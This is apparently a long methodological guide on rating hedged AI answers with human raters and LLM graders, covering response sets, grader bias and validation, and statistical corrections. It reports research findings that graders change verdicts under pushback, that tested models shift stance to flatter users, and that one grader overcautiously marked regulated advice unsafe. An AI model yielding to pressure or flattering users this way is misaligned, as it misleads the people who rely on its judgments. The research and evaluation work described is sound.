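The easiest solution is to give raters an option for every combination of labels they might accept. For a yes/no question, this means adding "both are reasonable" and telling raters to use it whenever they would accept either label. "Unclear" isn't a good substitute, because a rater might choose it for an answer that makes no sense. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, selecting graders with one rating per item and the full set of options worked as well as using three ratings per item without the full set.

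Letting raters select every defensible label becomes impractical when there are many labels. With five labels, a rater could select any of 31 different sets, which is why researchers in one study reduced a five-point scale to two categories. In an opinion study, raters could choose a single label for most answers and have a "both" option only for pairs that a pilot shows are hard to separate, such as "hedged yes" and "no position".

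If researchers already have forced-choice labels, they can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to adjust the rest. In the ten-rater example, six of the eight who chose "no" also accepted "yes", a rate of 75%. Suppose 40% of raters chose "yes" for another answer and 60% chose "no". The estimated share who would accept "yes" is

0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.85

In the experiments, this adjustment worked almost as well as having the full response sets. It took 100 paired ratings according to the main text, but 200 according to the appendix. The test was easier than a real study would be, because the researchers simulated the human response sets using a single rate for all items in a task, just as the adjustment does.

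A single rate for all answers could fail badly on opinions. If all ten raters choose "no" for the answer "Voting should never be compulsory", the formula estimates that 75% would also accept "yes", which is absurd. Researchers should estimate the rate separately for plain and hedged answers, and check each rate on answers they didn't use to estimate it.

Researchers without any response sets can still test how much their result depends on the missing information. If 20% of raters chose "yes" and 80% chose "no", at least half of all raters would accept "yes" if at least 37.5% of those who chose "no" would also have accepted it (0.20 + 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.50). The researchers can then ask whether a rate that high is plausible.

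The last resort is to compare the full distributions of forced choices instead of the majority labels, but the advice on how to do this is inconsistent. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The main text of the earlier version recommends putting the human distribution first, but a caption in its appendix reports that the opposite order worked better. The code notes recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that is safer because it is the same in either order.

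### Is disagreement information?

Response sets record one rater's doubts. Disagreement between raters can also be worth keeping, but a majority vote or an adjudicator's decision removes it. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that researchers too often treat such variation as noise to minimize, when some of it arises because the judgment is subjective or several answers are plausible. Plank also lists public datasets that keep every rater's label.

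Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that a majority vote can make labels inconsistent. If different groups of raters label two posts containing the same offensive phrase, one post may be labelled hate speech and the other not, even though every rater was consistent, because the label depends on who happens to be in the majority. The paper also cites earlier research in which raters' political affiliation affected whether they saw a political statement as neutral, which is a serious concern for anyone who scores political opinions.

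Researchers tested whether individual labels are useful by training a model to predict each rater's labels separately. They used 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had checked for hate speech, and a larger set of Reddit posts that 82 raters had labeled for emotions. Across seven yes/no tasks, this worked as well as or better than training on majority labels. Disagreement among the predicted labels also predicted how much the raters disagreed better than standard measures of the model's uncertainty. This suggests that the raters' disagreement was partly systematic, because a model couldn't predict purely random carelessness from the text of a post.

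Keeping this information takes little effort. Researchers can store one row for each rating instead of one final label for each answer:

| Answer | Rater | Round | Reasonable labels | Forced label | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | R1 | 1 | Yes, no | No | Version 2 |
| 0417 | R2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Version 2 |
| 0417 | R1 | 2 | Yes, no | Yes | Version 2 |

Anyone can calculate a distribution from these rows, such as "80% accept yes, 80% accept no", but the distribution alone is less useful because it hides who gave which label. If ten raters split 50–50 on each of ten answers, the same five people might have said "yes" every time, or a different five each time. The first pattern suggests that raters are applying the codebook in two ways, while the second suggests chance or answers that divide people differently.

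A study can also report its result as a range that reflects this uncertainty. Suppose raters accept only "takes a position" for 40 of 100 answers, only "no position" for 25, and both labels for 35. The model took a position in 40% to 75% of its answers, depending on how we count the 35. If a second model's rate is 20%, with no ambiguous answers, the first model took positions more often however we count them. If the second model's rate is 60%, the comparison depends on how we count them, and the researchers should say so.

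### When a distribution hides bad rating

A 70–30 split might mean the answer has two reasonable readings, but it might also come from careless raters or a badly written rule. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) objects to treating every label as equally valid, because all rating contains some noise. If 20% of raters pick "yes" or "no" at random, even answer A, the plain yes, will get about 10% "no".

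Response sets have the same weakness, because a rater who ticks both labels to save time looks just like one who has noticed a real ambiguity. Plain answers can reveal the shortcut, since nobody who has read "Yes. Voting should be compulsory" should accept "no".

More freedom for raters can also produce more false alarms. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to look for faulty items in two tests made of paired sentences. Models that had to choose between the two sentences almost always chose the test's intended answer. On one test, they found 38–46% of the faulty pairs. Models that rated each sentence separately found 68–75%, but they also flagged more sound pairs. Separate ratings aren't response sets, so this is only an analogy, but the same trade-off could arise when raters may accept several labels.

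According to the code notes, even quick, noisy response sets are good enough for choosing between graders, because human mistakes affect the comparison for every grader. In the simulation behind this claim, the graders' readings were made by adding random changes to the human ones, so no grader shared the raters' mistakes. If hurried raters overlook hedges and one grader overlooks them too, the mistakes will favor that grader.

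How much disagreement to keep depends on the question. Kraus and Kroll place rating tasks on a scale from observable to subjective. If raters disagree about whether an answer contains the words "as an AI", at least one of them has made a mistake, because only one label is correct. Whether an answer takes a position depends mostly on how that is defined, though some cases are borderline. Whether it seems fair depends heavily on the rater's beliefs, so disagreement is part of the result.

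They also warn against forcing agreement on subjective questions. They retell the story of a study of television violence that aimed for high agreement. Its raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Some decisions need a single label. A filter has to block a text or let it through, and a table of results needs counts. Researchers can keep the distribution and still get one label by setting a threshold. The "strong case" answer counts as an endorsement if the threshold is at least half of raters accepting "yes", but not if it is at least 90%. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision. Researchers should set it in advance, as they do the codebook.

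### How to tell ambiguity from error

One useful test is to have the same raters relabel some answers after a few weeks, without seeing their first labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite work by Gordon and others that used raters' self-consistency to separate stable opinions from noise.

Forced choices alone are hard to interpret when raters label the same answers twice to test their consistency. A rater who makes random mistakes on 10% of yes/no labels will repeat the same label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A careful rater who finds both labels reasonable and picks one at random will repeat it only 50% of the time, and so will look less reliable. Response sets solve this problem because the careful rater should tick both labels each time.

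| What happens in the second round | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Two raters each repeat a different single label | They read the answer or the rule differently |
| The forced label changes, but the rater accepts both labels each time | The answer is ambiguous |
| The response set changes | The rater was careless or the rule is unclear |

Raters may remember their first labels, especially for striking answers, so the test works best with many similar answers and a long gap between the two rounds. It also can't detect a misunderstanding that a rater has in both rounds. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* who marked requests for missing information as incorrect would probably have marked them incorrect again.

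Another test compares how often raters disagree on hedged answers and on plain ones. If they disagree on 4% of plain answers and 30% of hedged ones, ordinary carelessness probably explains only a small part of the 30%, though raters may make more slips on hedged answers because they take more effort to read. The rest could come from an unclear codebook or from ambiguity in the answers. Rewriting the rule and giving the same answers to new raters helps to separate the two, because a clearer rule should reduce disagreement caused by the codebook but leave most of the disagreement caused by ambiguity.

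Repeated ratings from an automated grader need more caution. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models often gave the same text different scores in different runs, and in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. If a grader returns "yes" in six runs and "no" in four, the answer may be ambiguous or the grader may be unstable. Repeated runs on plain answers give a baseline. If the grader also splits 6 to 4 on a plain answer such as answer A, its split on a hedged answer can't be attributed to the hedge.

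## How do automated graders handle hedged answers?

An automated grader is a language model given instructions for scoring answers. It can label far more answers than people can, but its labels can change when an answer includes a few cautious phrases that don't affect its stance, or when the grader scores the same answer again.

### What goes into a grader?

Researchers write the grader's prompt, which normally contains instructions, categories, some examples and an output format. They also choose settings such as the model, the amount of randomness and how much of each answer to show the grader.

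Grading prompts vary greatly in detail. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the behavior of 14 historical figures, using a grading prompt only a few lines long. The grader is given a passage from the person's autobiography and the model's prediction, and must reply with one digit from 1 ("Refuses or off-base") to 5 ("Predicts specific outcome"). By contrast, *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured how serious language models' factual errors are, using a nine-level scale with three worked examples for each level.

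A grader's settings can matter as much as the wording of its prompt. Gulaya's prompt gives the grader only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, although replies with middling scores averaged about 2,800. In an opinion study, that cutoff could remove a verdict in the last paragraph and lead the grader to label a hedged yes as a non-answer.

Both of these graders compare a reply with a reference text. A stance grader has no correct answer to compare with, so it has to work out what the reply commits to. This changes most of the prompt:

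| Part | Grading correctness | Grading stance |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Compare the reply with the reference answer | Find the position the reply takes, whether or not it is a good one |
| Context | Question and reference answer | Question, and earlier messages if the reply depends on them |
| Categories | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | Separate labels for engagement, stance and hedging |
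| Examples | Right and wrong answers with caveats | At least one answer of each kind from A to F |
| Output | One grade | The sentence that states the position, then the labels |

Asking for the sentence makes the grader's mistakes easier to trace, as it does with human raters.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built a stance grader to test whether 13 models change their political stance to suit the user. The grader sees the policy question, some neutral facts and the model's reply, but not the user's identity or opinion, so it is partly blind to the experimental condition. It scores the reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right). This single scale mixes how extreme a position is with how firmly the reply states it.

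The grader also answers four yes/no questions about bias, including whether the response hedges one side more than the other. For example, "Compulsory voting raises turnout. Some critics suggest it might limit freedom" hedges only the critics' claim. A label for the overall amount of hedging would not show that difference.

### Does hedged wording change the score?

The clearest evidence that automated graders score hedged answers lower comes from a study of job interview answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta et al., 2025), seven language models graded answers to 100 interview questions. Each answer had a direct version and a hedged version, which added phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" but kept the same content. On a five-point scale, the direct answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610. All seven models scored the direct answers higher,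 and they also recommended hiring the hedging candidates less often.

The abstract describes this as 25.6% lower ratings for hedged answers. The drop between the two averages is about 20%, and the larger figure seems to be the gap divided by the hedged score.

Some of the penalty for hedging may be legitimate, since an employer might value a direct manner. But the graders also cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 direct ones, although both versions contained the same details. That difference could be due to chance. Attempts to remove the penalty worked for some graders, while others stayed as biased as before or became more so.

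Automated graders can also mark a correct answer wrong because it is hedged. An expert reviewed 340 answers that Wang's graders scored 2.0, meaning a moderate factual error. The expert would have scored 114 of them (33.5%) at 0 or 0.5, meaning correct or trivially imprecise. The first pattern Wang lists is the "verbose hedge", a correct answer with so many caveats that the grader treated it as uncertain. Wang doesn't report how many of the 114 fit this pattern, and some were marked down for other reasons, such as using a synonym or a rounded number. The review also covered only scores of 2.0, so it couldn't find wrong answers that graders had scored too leniently because of their caveats.

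The share of overly severe scores ranged from 15% to 55% across target models. If that spread is real, graders penalize some models' style more than others', which would distort comparisons between models. But the expert checked only 20 answers per model, so chance could produce most of the spread.

Generic padding affects some graders much more than others. Gulaya gave seven graders a reply that repeated the correct passage, then the same reply with padding added. Three Claude models gave both versions a perfect 5. GPT-4o's average fell from 5.00 to 3.35, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 4.15 to 1.20.

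In the same study, longer replies scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60 between length and score when the target model had no information about the person. Gulaya suggests that hedges, loosely related facts and offers to clarify the question looked like effort. A simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation is that refusals are short and deserve a 1, while real attempts are longer and deserve more.

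Wording can raise or lower scores, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the score of every hedged answer. They can test their own grader by writing direct and hedged versions of a few dozen answers. The hedging label should change between versions, but the engagement and stance labels should stay the same.

### How do graders score refusals?

Gulaya's scale has no separate category for refusals. A refusal should score 1, but so should an attempt that is completely off the mark, while an ordinary wrong prediction scores 2. Gulaya searched for phrases such as "I cannot confirm" and found 192 refusals. Their scores, each an average from five graders, had a mean of 1.27:

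| Average score | Share of the 192 refusals |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 82.8% |
| 2.0 or above | 9.4% |
| 3.0 or above (included in the row above) | 3.1% |

Refusals tended to score too high when they recited related facts or named the missing information. Some of these high scores may be right, because the phrase search used to find refusals can also match replies that do make a prediction.

A larger search suggests that the error also depends on how a model refuses. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 7.5% of the time, and those refusals scored 1.38 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on fewer people and different questions, refused 21.2% of the time, and its refusals scored 1.62 on average. Sonnet's refusals often described plausible behavior before declining to predict, and the graders seem to have given credit for those descriptions.

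If every refusal should score 1, this adds 0.075 × 0.38 = 0.03 points to Haiku's overall average and 0.212 × 0.62 = 0.13 to Sonnet's. This 0.1-point bias between the models could change the result of a close comparison but would hardly affect a large difference. Gulaya had already fixed the analysis plan and left the scores unchanged, but proposes scoring refusals separately in future.

Graders can be consistent when refusal is a separate yes/no question. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six graders whether each reply refused, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave warnings and was culturally sensitive. They translated the replies into five languages and checked whether each grader's labels stayed the same. On requests about violence and other overt harms, each grader's agreement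 across languages (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.86 and 0.99 for refusal, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.80 for cultural sensitivity.

The graders also interpreted some questions differently. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies unsafe because, unlike the other graders, it treated such advice as unsafe for a language model to give. Command-A was more likely than the others to mark a reply as containing enough warnings. An undefined category such as "balanced" could cause the same problem in an opinion study, because one grader might check whether each side gets equal space and another whether the reply avoids a verdict.

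Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had a model rewrite each advice reply in ten ways, including making the endorsement weaker or stronger, and checked whether the labels changed. They treat the rewrites as having the same meaning, which is reasonable for a safety label. But a stance grader should change its hedging label when "this is a good idea" becomes "this may be a good idea".

### Do verdicts survive repetition?

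Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three graders three times each with the same prompt and settings. Alpha between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the graders judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their source, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie. Even the best grader, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

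The obvious remedy is to turn off random sampling, so that the grader always gives the same output. But this only hides the uncertainty. The table shows accuracy on the summaries, averaged over consistent and inconsistent ones:

| Grader | Average single run | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

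Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off reduces accuracy, but the losses are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking a majority vote has a clearer benefit, but it gains only one to three points and triples the cost.

Newer graders can be much steadier. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. It repeated each question, added a meaningless string of characters to the prompt, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, 2% to 9% of a grader's verdicts changed. The two studies used different tasks, settings and measures, so the improvement may not all come from better models.

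### What happens when someone challenges the verdict?

*Jagged Judges* also tested what happens when someone disputes a grader's verdict. The graders judged safety, toxicity, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether replies to questions from Anthropic's political bias test hedged or refused. Each judgment had a yes/no version and a version scored from 1 to 5, making 14 tasks in all.

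After the first verdict, the researchers pushed back for up to ten turns. Some of the pushback followed a script, and some came from another model that adapted its arguments to the grader's replies. The table shows how many verdicts changed, averaged over the nine graders:

| Task | Scripted pushback, five kinds | Adaptive pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging, yes/no | 12–54% | 64% |
| Hedging, 1–5 | 11–32% | 72% |
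| Refusal, yes/no | 27–69% | 68% |
| Refusal, 1–5 | 23–50% | 65% |
| Toxicity, yes/no | 14–25% | 69% |
| Toxicity, 1–5 | 10–19% | 62% |

Under the more effective scripts, verdicts on hedging and refusal were much less stable than verdicts on toxicity. The 1–5 versions look steadier partly because a change counted only if the score moved by at least two points.

Averaged over graders, 25–71% of verdicts changed under scripted pushback and 62–91% under adaptive pushback, depending on the task. The paper's headline gives these ranges as true of every grader, but individual graders varied more widely. On the yes/no hedging task, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its verdicts, averaged across all kinds of pushback, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%. The adaptive figures count a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded. In a single adaptive conversation, about half of the verdicts had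 changed by the tenth turn.

Stability on repetition didn't predict stability under pushback. Claude Opus 4.6 changed least on repetition (2%) but kept only 51% of its verdicts under pushback. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 changed most on repetition (9%) but kept 81%.

Pushback usually lowered accuracy on the tasks with known correct labels. Of the verdicts that graders changed, 56–63% moved away from the correct label under scripted pushback, and 70% did under adaptive pushback. This doesn't show that graders are more likely to abandon correct verdicts than wrong ones, because if a grader is right 70% of the time and changes yes/no verdicts at random, 70% of the changes will be for the worse. The hedging and refusal tasks had no correct labels, so we can't tell which of the changes on those tasks were improvements.

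The researchers chose borderline items for most tasks. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower than on borderline items, while adaptive pushback changed about the same share. They didn't test people in the same way, so we don't know whether human raters would change their verdicts less often. The results may also contain some measurement error, because GPT-5 judged from each grader's reply whether the verdict had changed, and a grader under pressure may hedge.

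Most studies collect one verdict from a grader and never challenge it, so the figures for repetition are more relevant to them than the results for pushback. The pushback results are mainly a reason to avoid follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" and debates between graders. In both cases, a grader may change its verdict simply because it was challenged.

### What does a panel add?

Researchers can reduce the influence of any one grader by using several and combining their results. They can take the majority label for categories and the mean or median for scores. The median is less sensitive to a single odd score. Fu and colleagues used the mean for stance and the majority for their yes/no questions. Wang averaged two graders' scores if they were within one point of each other, and otherwise added a third grader and took the median.

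Automated graders also need two steps to score hedged answers. Suppose two graders give answer B a stance score of 8 out of 10, and a third classifies it as taking no position. If the prompt forces the third grader to record a 5, the mean is 7, which matches none of the three judgments. It is better to decide by majority vote whether the answer takes a position, then take the median stance score from the graders that classified it as taking one.

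Averaging makes scores more reliable. If a single grader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* similar graders has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In Wang's study, the intraclass correlation was 0.374 for one automated grader and 0.66 for one human rater. By this formula, it would rise to 0.64 with three automated graders and 0.85 with three human raters. Wang's three human raters did reach 0.85, and it would take about ten automated graders to match them.

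But averaging can't remove a mistake that the graders share. All seven graders in the hiring study gave hedged answers lower scores, so a panel of all seven would have done the same, more consistently. Choosing models from different developers helps with errors specific to one company's models, including scoring their own answers too high. It helps less if all the graders misread hedges in the same way, or if the codebook has no rule for hedged answers.

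The table shows the effect on 1,000 yes/no labels when three graders are each wrong 10% of the time. In the last column, all three get the same 50 answers wrong, which is half of each grader's mistakes.

| | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority labels | 28 | 58 |
| Answers on which the panel splits | 270 | 142 |
| Wrong majorities among the splits | 27 | 8 |
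| Wrong labels that are unanimous | 1 | 50 |

If the graders' mistakes are independent, the error rate falls to 2.8%, as in the earlier example of three human raters. If half of the mistakes are shared, it falls only to 5.8%, and adding more graders that share those mistakes could not bring it below 5%.

A panel's average also depends on which graders are in it. Gulaya's five main graders ranked replies similarly, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.93, but alpha was only 0.659 because some gave higher scores than others. Adding two Gemini models, which scored about a point higher, lowered alpha to 0.535. Researchers should therefore use the same panel for every answer they compare.

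The political sycophancy study by Fu and colleagues compared human ratings of stance with those of a panel of three graders from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The OpenAI and Google graders were also among the models being tested. On 100 replies to users who had revealed both an identity and an opinion, the panel's average score correlated at 0.626 with human ratings, though with a sample this size the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.73. That is good enough to detect broad differences between groups of replies, but not to trust the score of any single reply.

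The graders agreed closely with one another when users revealed nothing, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less about how far a reply shifted from that baseline. When users revealed both an identity and an opinion, the correlations for the shift ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. The human check used replies from this difficult condition, so the panel might match people better on simpler replies.

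Agreement on shifts is lower partly because a shift is the difference between two scores and contains the errors of both. Suppose each set of scores has a reliability of 0.90 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.70. If the sets have equal variance and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67. A study of how users change a model's stance therefore needs a more reliable grader than a study of the stance itself.

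### Which answers should go to people?

A split panel is a useful sign that an answer needs human attention. In *Jagged Judges*, the smaller the majority among the nine first verdicts, the more often verdicts changed under pushback, with an average correlation strength of 0.59. Repeating the question and swapping the order of the arguments predicted these changes less well (0.42 and 0.37). The link with majority size was somewhat weaker for the hedging tasks, where most correlations were between 0.39 and 0.58.

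Panel graders may disagree partly because an item is ambiguous. On one safety dataset, a type of scripted pushback changed 37% of yes/no verdicts on items that had divided human annotators, compared with 27% on items where the annotators were unanimous. People who review split answers should therefore be able to record more than one reasonable label, and they should not see the panel's labels before recording their own.

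However, when graders split, their verdict is likely to be unstable but may still be correct, and unanimous graders can all be wrong. In the table's first scenario, people who reviewed the 270 split answers could correct 27 of the 28 wrong labels. In the second, they would review 142 split answers and correct only 8 of the 58 wrong labels, because the graders agreed on the other 50. Researchers should therefore also send people a random sample of the answers on which the graders agreed. In the second scenario, a sample of 100 would contain about six mistakes, enough to show that the graders share a problem.

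## How can an automated grader be checked against people and corrected?

Researchers can check a grader by having people label a *validation sample*, which is a subset of the answers it graded. They can also use the errors they find to correct the grader's results for the answers nobody checked.

### How to draw and read a validation sample

1. Draw answers at random from every target model, leaving out any that helped to write the grader's prompt.
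2. Add extra answers that are probably hard, such as those with hedging phrases or those that split a panel of graders. Record the chance that each answer had of being chosen.
3. Have at least two people label the answers blind and independently, with the grader's labels hidden too.
4. Weight each answer by 1 divided by its chance of being chosen, so that the hard cases don't count for too much.
5. For each target model, make a table of the human labels against the grader's.

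Suppose a grader finds a position in 2,100 of 14,000 answers, or 15%. Because positions are rare, researchers check 1 in 10 of those 2,100 answers and 1 in 50 of the rest.

| Grader's label | All answers | Checked by people | People: position | People: no position | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2,100 | 210 | 80 | 130 | 10 |
| No position | 11,900 | 238 | 4 | 234 | 50 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real positions that the grader finds, and *specificity* is the share of answers without a position that it labels correctly. With the weights, sensitivity is 800/1,000 = 80% and specificity is 11,700/13,000 = 90%. Leaving out the weights would overstate sensitivity as 80/84 = 95% and understate specificity as 234/364 = 64%.

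The sensitivity figure depends heavily on the four positions the grader missed, because each stands for 50 answers. If the sample had contained five missed positions, the estimate would have been 76%. Checking more of the answers labeled "no position" would make the estimate steadier.

Overall accuracy, like percent agreement, is misleading here because one label dominates. The grader is right 89% of the time, but a grader that labeled every answer "no position" would be right 93% of the time.

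### What does the human consensus leave out?

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on their consumer websites and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The models replied to descriptions of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. GPT-4o then graded whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing.

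Two people rated replies from a 500-reply validation sample without knowing which model or access mode had produced them. The sample covered all four models, both access modes and the full range of the grader's scores. Klem and Peters compared the grader's scores with each person's ratings, and then with the shared rating on replies where the two people agreed.

Comparing the grader with people only where they agree leaves out the answers that divided them, which are probably the hardest. Suppose two people agree on 80 of 100 answers, and the grader matches them on 76. Its accuracy on those 80 is 95%, but its accuracy on all 100 could be from 76% to 96%, depending on the other 20. If the grader finds a position in all 20 and an adjudicator would find one in only 8, those answers alone make the grader's overall share of answers with a position 12 percentage points too high. Researchers should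 adjudicate the disputed answers and report accuracy on them separately, or use response sets where more than one label is defensible.

The grader's errors could also have affected the comparison between access modes. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 percentage points more often on its website than through its programming interface, but some of that gap could be error if the grader misread the website's style more often. One of the study's measures needed no grader. The models saw both sides of the same conflict and had to give one of two fixed verdicts each time, so the researchers could simply count how often a model cleared both people of blame. Access mode still mattered on this measure. ChatGPT cleared both people 24.2 points more often on its website than through its programming interface, while DeepSeek did so 39.3 points less often on its website.

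### Could the grader replace a human rater?

People also disagree with one another, so an accuracy of 85% might be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the grader with individual human raters instead of a fixed standard. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 answers:

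1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each answer, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the grader, and how many agree with the excluded rater.
3. Calculate how often the grader does at least as well as the excluded rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the grader's figure is significantly higher than the rater's figure minus *ε* (epsilon), an allowance for the grader being cheaper.
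5. Repeat this for each rater, and correct the significance tests for the number of comparisons.
6. Pass the grader if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose the grader does better than rater 3 on 10 of 100 answers, worse on 12 and equally well on 78. The grader then does at least as well as the rater on 88% of answers, and the rater does at least as well as the grader on 90%. If *ε* is 0.2, the grader's 88% has to be significantly above 70%, and it easily is. If *ε* is 0.1, it has to be significantly above 80%, and it isn't after correcting for three comparisons (p is about 0.046 before the correction).

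A pass therefore means that the grader is not much worse than a human rater, with *ε* setting how much worse it may be. Calderon and colleagues suggest an *ε* of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when *ε* was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should fix *ε* in advance, as with the codebook, and explain their choice.

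The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. But a model could pass on one kind of label and fail on another. When rating images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on color but struggled with shape. An opinion study should therefore test the grader separately on engagement, stance and hedging.

A grader can also pass the test because most items get the same label. In a set of article summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A Mistral model with similarly lopsided scores passed the test for that label, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Giving rare labels more weight in the test reduces this risk.

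### A test that doesn't need the same raters throughout

Many datasets have several human labels for each answer but no group of raters who labeled them all. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test for this case:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers, with replacement.
2. For each answer, pick three human labels at random. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the grader's label.
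3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Repeat this many times. The grader passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, the mixed alpha is higher than the human alpha minus a margin.

The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If human alpha is 0.60, the grader may lower it by up to 0.04.

When prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, 18 models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Omar and colleagues counted 95 passes when they used each model's best prompt, but choosing the best of several attempts makes passing easier. About 100 answers were often enough for the test.

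One of their image datasets had known correct labels, so they could check whether the right graders passed the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### What does a pass mean when people agree poorly?

Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with one another. A grader that labels at random agrees with people only by chance. In a panel of three, it belongs to two of the three pairs, so it cuts alpha by roughly two-thirds. When human alpha is 0.60, the loss is 0.40, far more than the margin of 0.04. When human alpha is 0.09, the loss is only 0.06, which is within the margin of 0.091, so a random grader can pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random graders began to pass only when human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only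 when human alpha is at least 0.2.

When human raters agree poorly, the results of the test by Calderon and colleagues are noisier, which usually makes it harder for the grader to pass. But careless raters are also easier to beat. With many categories, the grader and the excluded rater may often both match none of the other raters, and each of these ties counts in the grader's favor.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a grader scores answers as every group of people would. In the simulations, a grader that matched the larger of two groups of raters usually passed, even though the smaller group labeled the answers differently. If most raters in a political study lean the same way, researchers can run the test separately for each political group, provided each answer has at least three labels from that group.

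### How to correct the grader's share

A grader can pass either test and still find positions too often. If researchers know its sensitivity and specificity, they can use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening to correct the share of answers it reports as taking a position.

Let *θ* be the true share of answers that take a position and *p* the share that the grader reports. The grader's "position" labels include the real positions it finds and the other answers it mislabels:

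*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives

*p* = (1 − specificity) + *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the grader labels 15% of the 14,000 answers as positions, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected share is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7.1%, which is 1,000 answers. The grader found 800 of these and mislabeled another 1,300 answers as positions.

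With these error rates, the raw share is too high when the true share is below one third and too low when it is above. The formula can also give an impossible result. If the grader had reported 8%, the corrected share would have been −2.9%, which researchers would report as zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Apart from small adjustments, it uses this standard error:

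√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₁ is sensitivity, *q*₀ is specificity and *n* is the number of answers the grader labeled. People found a position in *m*₁ of the validation answers and none in the other *m*₀.

If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are both 100, the 95% interval is about 7.9 points either side of 7.1%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in specificity, because most answers take no position and even a small error rate among them adds many false positives. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels gives a ratio of about four answers without a position to each one with a position. With 160 answers that take no position and 40 that take one, the margin falls to about 6.4 points.

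### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the grader's average on the unlabeled answers and adds the average human-minus-grader difference on a labeled sample:

estimate = grader's average on unlabeled answers + average of (human label − grader's label) on the sample

Suppose people label 200 random answers and find a position in 7.0%, while the grader finds one in 14.5% of the same answers. The grader's share is 7.5 points higher, so if it finds a position in 15% of the unlabeled answers, the corrected share is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5%. The same correction works for average stance scores. If researchers oversampled hard answers, they have to weight the differences between the human and grader results.

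A tuned version lets researchers decide how much to rely on the grader:

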